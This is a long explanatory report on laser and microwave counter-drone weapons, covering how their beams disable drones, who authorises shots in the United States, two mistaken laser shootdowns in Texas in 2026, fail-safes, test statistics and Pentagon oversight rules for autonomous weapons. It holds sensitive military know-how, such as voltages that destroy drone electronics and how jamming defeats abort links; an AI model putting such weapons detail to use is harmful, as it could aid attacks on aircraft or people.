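If the software picks the aimpoint, it influences how severe the damage is, even when a person fires. A beam on a drone's camera may only blind it, whereas a beam on its wing may bring it down on whatever is below. An operator who approves the drone as a target may not have considered this difference.

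### Microwaves hit everything in the beam

A microwave weapon fills a cone of air with radio energy, so it needs no specific aimpoint on the drone. The wiring of any drone inside the cone picks up the energy like an antenna. In *A Multi-physics Simulation Framework for High-power Microwave Counter-unmanned Aerial System Design*, Jafari and Anbarjafari (2026) simulate a weapon at 2.45 gigahertz, a frequency microwave ovens also use. Wires about 6 cm long, half the wavelength, pick up the most energy. A field of 300 volts per metre would induce about 45 volts in such a wire, while the transistors that control a drone's motors typically break down at 20 to 40 volts.

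The simulation covers five circuits: satellite navigation, camera, flight controller, motor controller and battery management. Jafari and Anbarjafari count the drone as disabled if any critical circuit fails. If p₁ to p₅ are the chances that each circuit fails, then

chance of disabling the drone = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Several moderate chances of failure can combine into near certainty. The paper's 25 kW weapon produces about 247 volts per metre at 40 m. With the paper's failure thresholds, the formula gives a kill probability above 99% at that field strength. But the paper reports only about 30% at that distance, which matches the chance that the motor controller alone fails. The lower figure may be right for a drone that can keep flying by camera after losing satellite navigation. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so its kill probabilities are rough guides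 at best. Adding random variation in aim, wiring and power lowered the reported figure at 40 m further, to 13%.

Because a microwave beam is wide, its operator selects an area of sky rather than the single drone a laser operator would select. The simulated beam is about 14 degrees wide, so at 40 m it covers a circle 10 m across. A friendly drone or a hobbyist's quadcopter in that area gets the same dose as the attackers. If the operator selects a group of six drones, as US policy allows, and a seventh strays into the beam, nobody has selected the seventh. The operator therefore has to know what else is in the beam, as well as whether the six are hostile.

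With a microwave weapon, however, approval takes less time per drone. *Performance Evaluation of High Power Microwave Systems Against UAVs* (2025) describes guns and lasers as inherently limited to engaging targets one after another, while a microwave beam reaches every drone within it almost at once. In the worked example, one approval and one burst might replace eight separate shots if the drones flew close enough together.

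With short pulses of 500 kW, Jafari and Anbarjafari's weapon has a 90% chance of disabling a drone out to about 88 m. A drone flying at 40 m/s crosses that distance in 2.2 seconds, so a person would have to approve the shot before the drone came within range. More powerful weapons can reach farther and leave more time for approval.

AI could adjust the beam as well as aim it. The 2025 survey of countermeasures suggests that software could analyze a swarm's behavior and adjust the weapon's power and area of effect. If software sets the area, it also determines which objects the beam hits, so an operator who has approved an attack on "the swarm" may not know what the weapon will damage.

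### Which weapons exist, and who fires them

The Navy's first operational laser was a 30 kW weapon called LaWS, which the USS Ponce carried from 2014 to 2017. Sailors aimed it with a handheld controller while watching a drone and its aimpoint on a screen.

Its successor HELIOS, a 60 kW laser made by Lockheed Martin, is part of Aegis, the combat system that links a destroyer's radar and weapons. In a 2021 land test, Aegis passed HELIOS the track of a fast target, and HELIOS then followed it optically and fired. A Lockheed manager said in 2022 that "the operator can aim for the UAV optical sensor" or bring down the whole drone. This suggests that a person chooses the effect, but the remark was a sales pitch, not a firing procedure. The Congressional Research Service doesn't specify whether someone must approve each shot or Aegis could order one by itself.

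The HELIOS laser shot down four drones in a demonstration at sea in 2025, according to Lockheed statements in Digi24's *O arma laser experimentală a Marinei SUA a doborât patru drone*. In early 2026, the USS Preble was still the only ship with HELIOS. Eight other destroyers had ODIN, a weaker laser that dazzles drones' sensors but doesn't destroy the drones.

In April 2025 the Navy's acting chief said he was not ready to go "all in" on buying lasers. By September 2026 the Navy's top officer had ordered the service to get high-energy lasers to sailors as soon as possible, according to *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026).

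In September 2026, the US Army signed a $464.8 million contract with AeroVironment for the LOCUST X3, a 30 kW laser. The company calls this the first production contract for a directed-energy weapon in US history and expects to deliver "well into the dozens" over the next few years (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons*). AeroVironment claims that the laser can shoot down medium and large drones several kilometres away for less than $5 a shot. The laser's power is well below the 100 kW that some analysts thought necessary, but the manufacturer's claim needs independent testing.

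The LOCUST X3 can connect to Lattice, Anduril's command software, so that other sensors and weapons can work with it, but the connection alone doesn't determine who may fire. Lawrence writes that border officers and soldiers fired LOCUST lasers in two mistaken shootdowns in Texas in early 2026, but doesn't explain how much the software did. *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026) reports that the military used a laser against three drug cartel drones in Texas in August. The Army now wants lasers that fit any vehicle in its motor pool, according to an October report, *Army Wants High-Energy Laser Weapons It Can Put On "Any Vehicle"* (Trevithick, 2026).

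The Army has also shown Hegseth three other lasers at the White Sands range in New Mexico: the 20 kW AMP-HEL, the 50 kW DE M-SHORAD and the 300 kW IFPC-HEL. This list comes from the Russian news site Life.ru, a weak source, although the Congressional Research Service also gives 300 kW for the largest. Life.ru also reports that a Pentagon official said the technology now in use does not select and engage targets by itself. The Phalanx contradicts that claim if it covers all American weapons. The official may have meant only these lasers, which would imply that a person fires them, but the statement is too general to prove it.

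Other countries are also buying lasers. In December 2025 Israel's defence ministry gave the military its first operational Iron Beam, a laser for use against rockets and drones. Britain ordered DragonFire lasers for its destroyers in November 2025, with the first due in 2027.

The best-known test result for a microwave weapon comes from Leonidas, made by the US company Epirus. Jafari and Anbarjafari report that it disabled all 49 drones of a swarm in a field test. That is much better evidence that one weapon can stop many drones than their own simulation, but we can't tell from the result alone how the operators chose the targets or gave permission to fire.

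### Beams against autonomous weapons

Directed-energy weapons can also stop autonomous weapons. Jammers cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so they do little against a drone that finds its own target or receives commands through a fibre-optic cable. A laser or microwave beam can stop either kind because it damages the drone's hardware.

David Stoudt, in Scientific American's *The Emerging Artificial Intelligence Era Faces a Growing Threat*, thinks that designers of autonomous machines underestimate this weakness. The cameras these machines depend on are especially vulnerable to lasers, including some that anyone can buy. Microwaves can enter through antennas, seams and unshielded wires, and the disruption often outlasts the burst. Stoudt advises a defence contractor on directed energy and leads the field's professional society, so he has an interest in the technology's success.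 But the physics he describes agrees with the simulations, and he also wants designers to add protection early, while it is cheap.

A crew could use a laser or microwave beam against its own side's drone if the drone stopped responding to commands and was within range and in view. Shielded wiring would make the drone harder to disable. A drone with a burnt-out camera may keep flying with its explosives on board, so the crew would have to track it until it came down.

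## Who authorises a laser or microwave shot

A commander or an operator gives the order to fire at a drone, as with a gun. But a beam weapon could also harm satellites, aircraft or people's eyes behind the drone, so those who protect them also have a say, even though they never see the drone. In the United States, some of these people can block a shot, while others can do little more than move aircraft out of its way.

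### What lies behind the target

A laser beam that misses a drone, or slips past its edge, continues in a straight line until something absorbs it or it spreads too thin to do harm, whereas a bullet that misses falls to the ground within a few kilometres.

Without losses in the air, a 20 kW infrared laser focused by a 30 cm mirror on a drone 2 km away would exceed a common eye-safety limit for about 150 km behind the drone. The beam narrows by 15 cm per kilometre before the drone and widens at about the same rate behind it. For ten seconds of exposure at the wavelength used earlier, the limit is 5 milliwatts per square centimetre, which the beam reaches when it has spread over 400 square metres. For a quarter of a second the limit is higher, but the distance is still about 95 km. Air would absorb and scatter some of the light, so the real distances would be shorter, but still far longer than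 the range at which the laser can burn a drone. A pilot would not see the beam, because infrared light is invisible.

At 500 km the same beam would be 75 m wide and much weaker than sunlight. It could still damage a satellite that photographs the Earth, because the satellite's telescope would focus the light onto a tiny part of its sensor.

Microwaves spread out much sooner than a laser beam. At 4 km, the field from the 25 kW weapon that Jafari and Anbarjafari simulated would be a hundredth of its strength at 40 m. That is too weak to burn out a drone's motor controller, but radio receivers respond to far weaker signals. Vincent (2026) notes in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* that jammers and other counter-drone tools can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners. A microwave crew therefore also needs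 clearance from the officials who manage radio frequencies.

### Satellites, aircraft and safety boards

The Laser Clearinghouse, an office under US Space Command, protects satellites from American military lasers. Its method is called predictive avoidance:

1. The laser's operators tell the Clearinghouse where the laser is, how powerful it is and how fast its beam spreads.
2. The Clearinghouse judges whether the beam could harm a satellite, and exempts the laser if it could not.
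3. If the laser is not exempt, the operators send the times and directions in which they plan to fire.
4. The Clearinghouse calculates from known orbits when a satellite will cross that part of the sky, and returns a list of open and closed windows.
5. The crew, or software on the laser, blocks firing during the closed windows.

If a crew must keep its beam one degree away from a satellite passing 550 km overhead at 7.6 km per second, the closed window lasts only about 2.5 seconds. A crew on a test range can easily wait that long, but for a crew under attack it is the whole dwell time in the earlier example, and a drone flying at 40 metres per second gets 100 m closer. A crew under attack also doesn't know in advance where the drones will come from, so it needs windows for a large region of sky and software that checks them as the laser turns. The software needs only orbital arithmetic, not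 AI, and it can only stop the laser from firing. Its accuracy depends on the list of orbits, which becomes outdated when a satellite manoeuvres.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which manages civilian air traffic, is the agency responsible for aircraft, but its power over a military shot is less clear. At military bases in the United States, the base commander decides how to respond to a drone. Guidance that Hegseth signed in December 2025 lets commanders act beyond the base's boundary (Smith, 2026, *DOW Task Force Issues Updated Counter-UAS Guidance for Homeland Installations*). This authority comes from section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code.

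Officials disagree about whether section 130i gives the FAA a veto. Mark Ditlevson, a nominee for a senior Pentagon post, told senators in February 2026 that the military didn't need the FAA's approval. In a letter asking three inspectors general to investigate, Senator Tammy Duckworth objected that the same law requires the Pentagon and the FAA to assess the risk to the airspace before the military uses its authority (Duckworth 2026). Both could be right, since the Pentagon could be required to assess the risk with the FAA without needing its approval.

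The armed services also review the safety of their lasers. In the Navy and Marine Corps, a Laser Safety Review Board checks details such as how far away the beam can injure eyes and how the crew can shut it off. The board approves a type of laser and the conditions for its use, not individual shots. *Directed Energy Weapons Ethical Implementation Obstacles* (Cannin, 2021) lists the Pentagon's approval process for the first operational use of a directed-energy weapon separately from the safety reviews.

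### The ban on blinding lasers

Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1995 and the United States joined in 2009, bans the use of laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. The ban covers weapons designed to blind the naked eye or the eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses. States that have joined the protocol also may not transfer such weapons to anyone.

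The protocol's ban depends on what a laser was designed to do, so many uses remain lawful. Armed forces may use lasers to destroy drones, measure distances, guide bombs, damage cameras or temporarily dazzle people. The ban also does not apply if a soldier is blinded as a side effect of a legitimate use, such as aiming a laser at a tank's optical sight. Armed forces must still take all feasible precautions against permanent blindness, including training their crews.

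Cannin, a US Air Force major who favours directed-energy weapons, thinks the allegations that they break the law rest on old and ambiguous texts. He also considers them more humane than conventional weapons because their effects are temporary and reversible. Protocol IV supports his first point for counter-drone lasers. His claim about reversible effects fits a dazzler much better than a laser that burns through a wing, and the damage is irreversible if that beam reaches a pilot's retina.

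The protocol's test also applies to AI that chooses aimpoints. Engineers may train software to find a drone's camera, but a laser weapon whose software targets human eyes to blind them would be illegal, no matter who fires it.

### Two mistaken shots in Texas

In February 2026, American personnel twice fired LOCUST lasers at the wrong objects near the Mexican border. The first time, near Fort Bliss, an Army base beside El Paso, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) fired a military laser with the Pentagon's permission. *Pentagon let CBP use anti-drone laser before FAA closed El Paso airspace* (Kim, Finley and colleagues, 2026) relies on unnamed sources for the Pentagon's role. *Laser weapon that shut down El Paso's skies was LOCUST system* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said CBP had fired the military's weapon.

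The FAA knew about the laser but had not cleared it. According to Duckworth, the agency said the Pentagon hadn't provided the data for a safety assessment. The FAA and the Pentagon had planned to meet about the laser later that month. On 14 February, the New York Times reported, citing internal emails, that a senior FAA lawyer had warned Pentagon and CBP officials for days that the agency would close the airspace unless the uncoordinated tests stopped. Ditlevson cited 14 months of coordination, but Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told a closed briefing that "it was not well coordinated".

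On 10 February the FAA announced a ten-day closure of the airspace over El Paso. It lifted the closure about eight hours later, after the White House intervened (Shepardson, 2026, *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents*, Reuters). By then airlines had cancelled fourteen flights, and some medical evacuation flights had taken other routes.

The administration blamed an incursion by Mexican cartel drones and said it had neutralized the threat. But a US official told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that the object now appeared to be a Mylar party balloon. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, FAA sign safety agreement over counter-drone laser* (2026) also identifies the target as Mylar balloons. Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) says the shot did not hit a target, which may mean only that it didn't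 hit a drone. The evidence best supports a balloon, though it comes largely from unnamed officials.

The second shot came about two weeks later near Fort Hancock, some 80 km southeast of El Paso. Fortune (2026) dates it to 26 February, while Shepardson gives the 25th. This time soldiers fired the laser and shot down a small drone. US officials confirmed to The War Zone that it belonged to CBP, and DefenseScoop reported that CBP had launched it without notifying the military task force assigned to the border.

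In a joint statement, the Pentagon, the FAA and CBP called the drone "seemingly threatening" and said it was in military airspace, far from commercial flights. The military must formally notify the FAA of any counter-drone action in US airspace, but it is unclear from the statement and the news reports whether it did so before this shot. The FAA restricted the airspace around Fort Hancock for four months.

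None of these accounts attributes either shot to AI. The laser's software may have helped track the objects, and it could in principle have mislabelled the balloon, but people fired both times. The evidence suggests that the agencies coordinated poorly. At El Paso, officials let CBP use the laser before the FAA had finished its safety assessment. At Fort Hancock, the soldiers didn't know another agency was flying a drone nearby.

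Better recognition software might have prevented the first mistake by telling a balloon from a drone. It probably wouldn't have prevented the second, because the object was a drone and the soldiers needed to know whose it was. A person was in the loop both times, but human approval is a weak safeguard if the person doesn't have the flight plan.

### What changed after Texas

On 7 and 8 March, officials from several agencies tested AMP-HEL, the Army's vehicle-mounted version of the laser, at White Sands. They fired it for several seconds at the fuselage of a retired Boeing 767, and defence officials reported no damage. The testers also flew aircraft behind simulated targets to show that the laser would not fire when it detected an aircraft's signal. It once shut down unexpectedly because it had detected an aeroplane that was not part of the test, miles away and approaching an airport in Albuquerque.

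The FAA and the Pentagon signed a safety agreement in April. The lasers "do not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft", according to the FAA's announcement (2026). DefenseScoop asked both agencies for the text of the agreement, but neither provided it. The shutdown is encouraging because nobody had staged it. But a shut-off that depends on aircraft signals protects airliners better than it protects small drones, many of which don't broadcast signals, so it might not have saved CBP's drone.

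In November, five departments, including Defense and Homeland Security, signed a wider agreement on counter-drone technology. They did not publish its text either. According to the announcement, which Vincent quotes, the FAA will quickly assess proposed systems, recommend ways to reduce risk and, if it wants more protection, restrict the airspace. The announcement doesn't mention any FAA power to forbid a shot. The FAA's strongest remedy is therefore to stop flights, which it did at El Paso because it couldn't prevent the use of the laser.

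The FAA's assessments may be quick. UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems* cites a Reuters report in which an FAA official said the agency had approved more than 1,000 requests to coordinate counter-drone measures and could clear some police systems within 24 hours.

### The Pentagon's push for faster approvals

In his memo of 28 September 2026, Hegseth tries to shorten the Pentagon's own reviews. Besides the ten-day target for legal reviews and the limit on repeated safety reviews, he tells approvers to grant interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable, so that operators can use a system while officials finish the paperwork. If another service or federal agency has already cleared the same equipment for the same use, approvers must rely on its documents.

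The memo also makes it harder to refuse a request. Anyone who rejects one must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office, according to ExecutiveGov. If an approver doesn't answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office.

A corrected copy of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record delays and denials as a "risk of inaction". The correction mostly concerns lawyers. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that completed legal reviews now reach the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser instead of a deputy general counsel. The task force's job is to get these weapons into use faster. The new version also omits a line about the deputy helping to coordinate a "fielding review".

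The case for speed is that a base without a working defence is also in danger. The Pentagon counts more than 1,000 drone incursions a month at the southern border. Devin Kowalski, an FBI official, told reporters in November that the government was planning for drones with explosive, biological or chemical payloads, and for panic in a crowd. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth as writing that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones. Some of the restrictions are hard to defend, such as requiring one service to repeat a test that another has already done.

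In March, before the memo existed, Duckworth warned that rushing counter-drone weapons into use at home without proper planning between agencies endangers air travellers. The memo could add to this danger, because an approver who refuses has to explain the decision to people who want more approvals, while ExecutiveGov mentions no similar duty for an approver who agrees too quickly.

The existing rules for firing still apply, including those under section 130i, and the memo doesn't authorize anyone to break the law or compromise public safety, according to the announcement carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. So the duty to assess the risk to aircraft remains.

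The memo's effect on safety will depend partly on what officials count as a material change, since only a material change justifies a second safety review. A laser that passed its review on a desert range may be moved, unchanged, to a site near El Paso's airport, where there are airliners behind its targets. Officials can order another review if they treat the new location as a material change.

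## Fail-safes and weapons testing

Officials who order a second safety review of a laser near El Paso need evidence from its fail-safes, and from tests of them, that the weapon will stop when something goes wrong. A fail-safe is a feature that puts a weapon in a safe state when a part, a link or a person fails. Each kind guards against a particular failure, and ordinary accidents can defeat any of them.

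### Limits on area, time and target type

The simplest fail-safes limit where a weapon may search, for how long and for which targets. They guard against a weapon that misses its target and keeps looking. A boundary on a stored map sets the area limit, and a clock sets the time limit. According to CNAS, autonomous American weapons apply the target limit by comparing what they detect with a library of approved targets and attacking nothing outside it.

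A mistyped coordinate can put the weapon's geographic boundary around the wrong area, and a navigation error can take the weapon across the boundary unnoticed. The target library fails when a harmless object resembles one of its entries.

The area a weapon may have to search for a moving target grows with the time since launch. If the US Navy's Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the 1980s found no ship where it expected one, it searched the whole area the ship could have reached since launch. A ship sailing at 30 knots can be anywhere within 15 nautical miles after half an hour, an area of about 700 square nautical miles. After an hour, the area is four times as large and probably contains more ships that are not targets.

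The same arithmetic explains why Pentagon leaders worried about LOCAAS, the small munition that searched for missile launchers. Suppose its search area contains 30 civilian lorries, and its software mistakes one lorry in 1,000 for a launcher. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999³⁰, or about 3%. With the same software and traffic density, doubling the area raises the chance to about 6%.

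### Arming interlocks

An arming interlock keeps a warhead or a beam disabled until certain conditions hold. It guards against drops, mishandling and premature firing. American standards for fuzes require at least two independent safety features, each released by a different physical event, such as the jolt of launch or a set distance of flight. A munition that is dropped may be jolted, but it stays unarmed because it has not flown the required distance. The sensor that shut down the Army's laser at White Sands when an airliner appeared is also an interlock.

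If two safety features each fail once in 1,000 times, and no single fault can disable both, they fail together once in a million times. If a faulty circuit disables both once in 10,000 times, they fail together about a hundred times as often. False alarms are also a safety problem, because crews can defeat an interlock by taping down a switch that keeps stopping the weapon for no good reason.

### Abort commands

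An abort command lets a person stop an engagement that has already begun. It guards against mistakes that the software cannot detect, such as a correct identification of the wrong drone. It works only if

time to notice + time to decide + time for the command to arrive < time until the damage is done

People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when an expected light comes on. They take longer, often several seconds, to notice an unexpected mistake on a busy screen. If the link runs through a satellite in geostationary orbit, the operator also sees a picture at least a quarter of a second old, and the command needs another quarter of a second to get back.

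The table assumes the whole process takes two seconds, which is quick. The lasers heat the same spot as in the earlier example, which needed about 100 kilojoules.

| Engagement | Time until the damage is done | What an abort after two seconds achieves |
|---|---|---|
| One microwave pulse | A small fraction of a second | Nothing, though it can prevent the next pulse |
| Laser, 300 kW on target | 0.3 seconds | Nothing |
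| Laser, 40 kW on target | 2.5 seconds | Stops the beam after 80% of the energy has arrived |
| Phalanx gun, 75 rounds a second | Depends on the first hit | Stops the gun after 150 rounds, which keep flying |
| Attack drone diving 300 m at 50 m/s | 6 seconds | Turns the drone away 200 m from the target |

A laser is easier to stop than a gun in one respect, because it leaves no shells in the air. This advantage shrinks as lasers get more powerful. At 300 kW, even an operator expecting the mistake would have less than a tenth of a second to spare.

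A weapon whose stop button takes effect only after it has burned through the target does not meet the U.S. Department of Defense's definition of "operator-supervised", even if someone monitors it constantly.

Jamming can make the abort command useless at any speed. A ship's gun is wired to its console, so jamming is mainly a problem for drones. Suppose a drone attacks a target 10 km from the drone's operator, and a jammer beside the target is as powerful as the operator's transmitter. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so with simple antennas the jammer's signal is 81 times as strong as the operator's when the drone is 1 km from the target. At 100 m it is almost 10,000 times as strong. The operator is therefore most likely to lose the link in the last seconds, when an abort is most urgent.

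Engineers can reverse the default, so that the drone attacks only while it keeps receiving a signal to continue. A broken link then stops the attack, but an enemy can also stop it by jamming the signal. Armed forces that face heavy jamming therefore have a strong reason not to build drones this way.

### When the link is lost

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it stops hearing from its operator. There are four common choices:

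- **Hold:** the drone circles and waits for the signal to come back. This suits a short dropout, but if the jamming continues, the drone runs out of power and comes down somewhere.
- **Return:** the drone flies home. To do so it must know where it is, and interference that blocks the radio link may block satellite navigation too. Its own side's air defences may also mistake it for an attacker.
- **Self-destruct:** the drone blows itself up, so that it can't stray or fall into enemy hands. Over a town, this drops explosives and debris on whoever is below.
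- **Continue:** the drone finishes the attack. Jamming can't stop it, and neither can an operator who sees a bus pull up beside the target.

American policy requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its intended time and area to break off or get new input from its operator. Without a link to the operator, it has to break off.

A better data link only partly solves the problem. CNAS notes that a link could have solved LOCAAS's problem with long searches, but would have raised the cost and introduced new vulnerabilities. The munition would also have needed one of the four behaviours above for when the link failed.

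### Self-neutralisation and logs

Self-neutralisation makes a weapon harmless after a set time, by destroying it, disabling its fuze or letting its battery run flat. This protects people who come across the weapon after the fighting has moved on. A 1907 treaty requires unanchored contact mines at sea to become harmless within an hour after the navy that laid them loses control of them. A 1996 protocol to the CCW limits failures in anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and a back-up mechanism must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

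Cold, corrosion or a hard landing can break the timer. Letting the battery run flat is more dependable because it doesn't rely on any part working, but the explosive remains and can injure someone who handles it.

Logs record what the sensors detected, what the software concluded and what the operator did, so investigators can use them to prevent the next mistake, but they can't stop one during an engagement. A munition destroys its log when it explodes unless it has already transmitted it, which is hard to do through jamming. If the clocks on two logs are a second apart, investigators may not be able to tell whether the operator pressed the button before or after the shot. Logs are also more useful when someone collects them. According to the Arms Control Association, a Senate draft of the 2027 defence bill would set up a repository of failures and near misses.

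### Verification, validation and operational testing

Verification checks whether engineers built the weapon to its specification, and validation checks whether that specification suits the job. For the frigate's gun, verification would establish that it fires only at objects above the set speed, while validation would test whether speed is a good enough sign of a missile in that strait. In an operational test, ordinary sailors use the gun in realistic conditions, with civilian traffic nearby and an opposing team that tries to fool them.

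The Department of Defense requires all this for autonomous weapons, however it buys them. It also requires new tests after any change to check that critical safety features still work. Testers must look for new operating states, meaning conditions the software can be in, such as searching, tracking or holding fire. If the rules for moving between states have changed, the whole weapon may need another operational test. A few lines of code could change those rules, for example by letting a gun go directly from searching to firing.

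### Why 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 trials

Suppose the true chance of an unintended engagement is p in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that n trials all go well is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, testers usually ask which p would produce such a record only 5% of the time. They solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, this gives

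p ≈ 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a single unintended engagement. At ten trials a day that takes 300 days. If one trial goes wrong, the team needs about 4,700 in total. And a weapon that just meets this standard would still cause about ten unintended engagements in a war with 10,000 shots.

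The same formula shows how little a demonstration proves. Leonidas disabled all 49 drones in a swarm, but its failure rate could still be as high as 6% per drone. Even that limit is too low, because the formula assumes independent trials and a microwave beam hits many drones at once.

The content of the trials also matters. Shooting down 3,000 drones over an empty desert doesn't test whether a laser would fire at anything else. If a friendly aircraft appears in one trial out of 50, only 60 of the 3,000 trials test the dangerous situation, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 5% per friendly aircraft.

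### Learned software and a changing enemy

The calculation assumes that the weapon and its surroundings stay the same. If the gun follows a fixed rule, such as a speed limit, engineers can find the point at which its behaviour changes and test on both sides of it. They have no list of such points for a neural network that learned from images. Agrawal's aimpoint software made larger errors on a drone missing from its training images, and engineers cannot test the software on drones that an enemy has not built yet.

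Strictly speaking, retraining the network also produces a new weapon with no test record. The Department of Defense wants testers to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data, which is sensible when the enemy changes its drones every few weeks. But running 3,000 new trials for every monthly update would mean 100 trials a day. In practice, testers have to assume that most of the old evidence still applies, and that assumption is weaker when the update changes more of the software.

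An enemy makes matters worse by seeking out the conditions in which the software fails. Suppose the software mistakes friendly drones for attackers half the time when the sun is low behind them, and the sun is in that position in one trial out of 10,000. The fault then has an 86% chance of never appearing in 3,000 trials. If the enemy discovers it and always attacks at sunset, half the friendly drones sent to meet the attack may be shot down by their own side.

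### What simulation can add

Engineers can simulate a million engagements overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as an airliner crossing a laser's path. They can repeat the same engagements after each update to see what changed. The Department of Defense asks for automated tools of this kind whenever feasible.

A million simulated runs without a wrong shot give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the rate of wrong shots, but only for the simulated world. If the programmers left out a cause that leads to a wrong shot once in 500 real engagements, no number of runs will reveal it. The kill probabilities from Jafari and Anbarjafari's microwave simulation didn't match its own formula, and only measurements on real drones could show which figures are closer to the truth. Simulated operators also don't get tired or tape down switches. Testers therefore still need live trials, partly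 to check the simulator.

A well-designed interlock can reduce the number of live trials needed by more than a simulator can. Suppose 30 trials without an error show that the software mistakes at most one airliner in 10 for a target, and 300 show that a separate shut-off misses at most one in 100. If the two fail independently, both will fail for at most about one airliner in 1,000. Showing this takes 330 trials, instead of the 3,000 needed to test the system as a whole. Confidence is somewhat lower because both bounds have to hold, and fog or a power fault that affects both the software and the shut-off would invalidate the estimate. But the shut-off follows a fixed rule, so its test results still apply after engineers retrain the software.

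### The Pentagon's test office

In the United States, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, decides whether the trials were realistic and numerous enough. The Director's office is separate from the armed services' own test teams. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called Sergeant York failed its tests. For autonomous weapons, the office oversees the standards for realistic testing. It also approves the test plans of the largest programmes and any others on its oversight list.

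In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and to end all contractor support within a week, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant functions, and his department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Unnamed sources in Military Times' *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (2025) instead attributed the cuts to the office's recent decision to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's missile defence project.

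The staffing table in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), adds up to 89 civilian posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 in January 2026. Over the same period, the oversight list fell from 265 programmes to 173. Part of that drop is harmless, since some programmes had finished testing, ended or merged.

The remaining staff told the auditors that they had too many programmes, some outside their expertise. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) mentions gaps in electronic warfare in particular, which testers need to understand to judge whether an abort command survives jamming. The office also oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast-track purchasing route, and its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests.

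GAO concluded that the cuts make troops more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon where this had happened, and it acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That trade makes sense for a radio that troops can send back, but an undiscovered fault in an autonomous weapon increases the operational risk he wanted to reduce.

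The office's budget would be cut next. The Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), a budget document that uses the Pentagon's new name, requests $112.4 million for operational testing oversight in 2027, down two-thirds from $336.1 million in 2026. Funding for live-fire testing, which examines what weapons do to targets and how well American equipment survives hits, would fall by 90%, from $108.1 million to $11.0 million. A third budget line, for test activities and analyses, would disappear.

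The same document requests $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $226 million. All but $1 billion of that appears to depend on a separate bill, which had little prospect of passing by late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. The remaining $1 billion is still about nine times the test office's whole request.

Congress had not settled the 2027 budget by then, so the cut was still a proposal. It may conflict with existing law. In a letter that the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released in August, Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed out that the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its job. The Senate's draft for 2027 would also make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies.

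Outsiders now have less information for judging the tests. On 30 July 2026 the office took 25 years of unclassified annual reports off its public website. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine the details into profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). The concern is plausible, since an enemy could use a report on what defeats a fail-safe to defeat it. But the watchdog group POGO (2026) found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site in mid-August, and removing only the links would have done little to stop a foreign intelligence service. POGO has archived the old reports, and federal law still requires the office to give Congress an unclassified version of each new one.

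## US rules on who may approve and use autonomous weapons

Test results go to the officials who decide whether a weapon may enter service. For American autonomous weapons, U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 names those officials and lists what they must check. The directive is department policy, not a law, so the defence secretary can rewrite it, and in June 2026 President Trump ordered him to do so. The latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023.

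### The judgment standard

Under the directive, designers must build weapons so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force, but nobody has to approve each shot. The Congressional Research Service explains that "judgment" here means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The frigate captain who put the gun in automatic mode for an hour could meet the standard without approving the shot at 12:40.

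In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right amount of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of a single weapon. A gun with seconds to stop a missile would presumably need a different amount from a munition that searches for lorries.

The directive does not require a human in the loop, though Pentagon officials sometimes describe it as if it did. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, an official claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected the same mistake before the 2023 revision, noting that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy. The 2023 text, which sets out how to get an autonomous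 weapon approved, doesn't use the phrase either.

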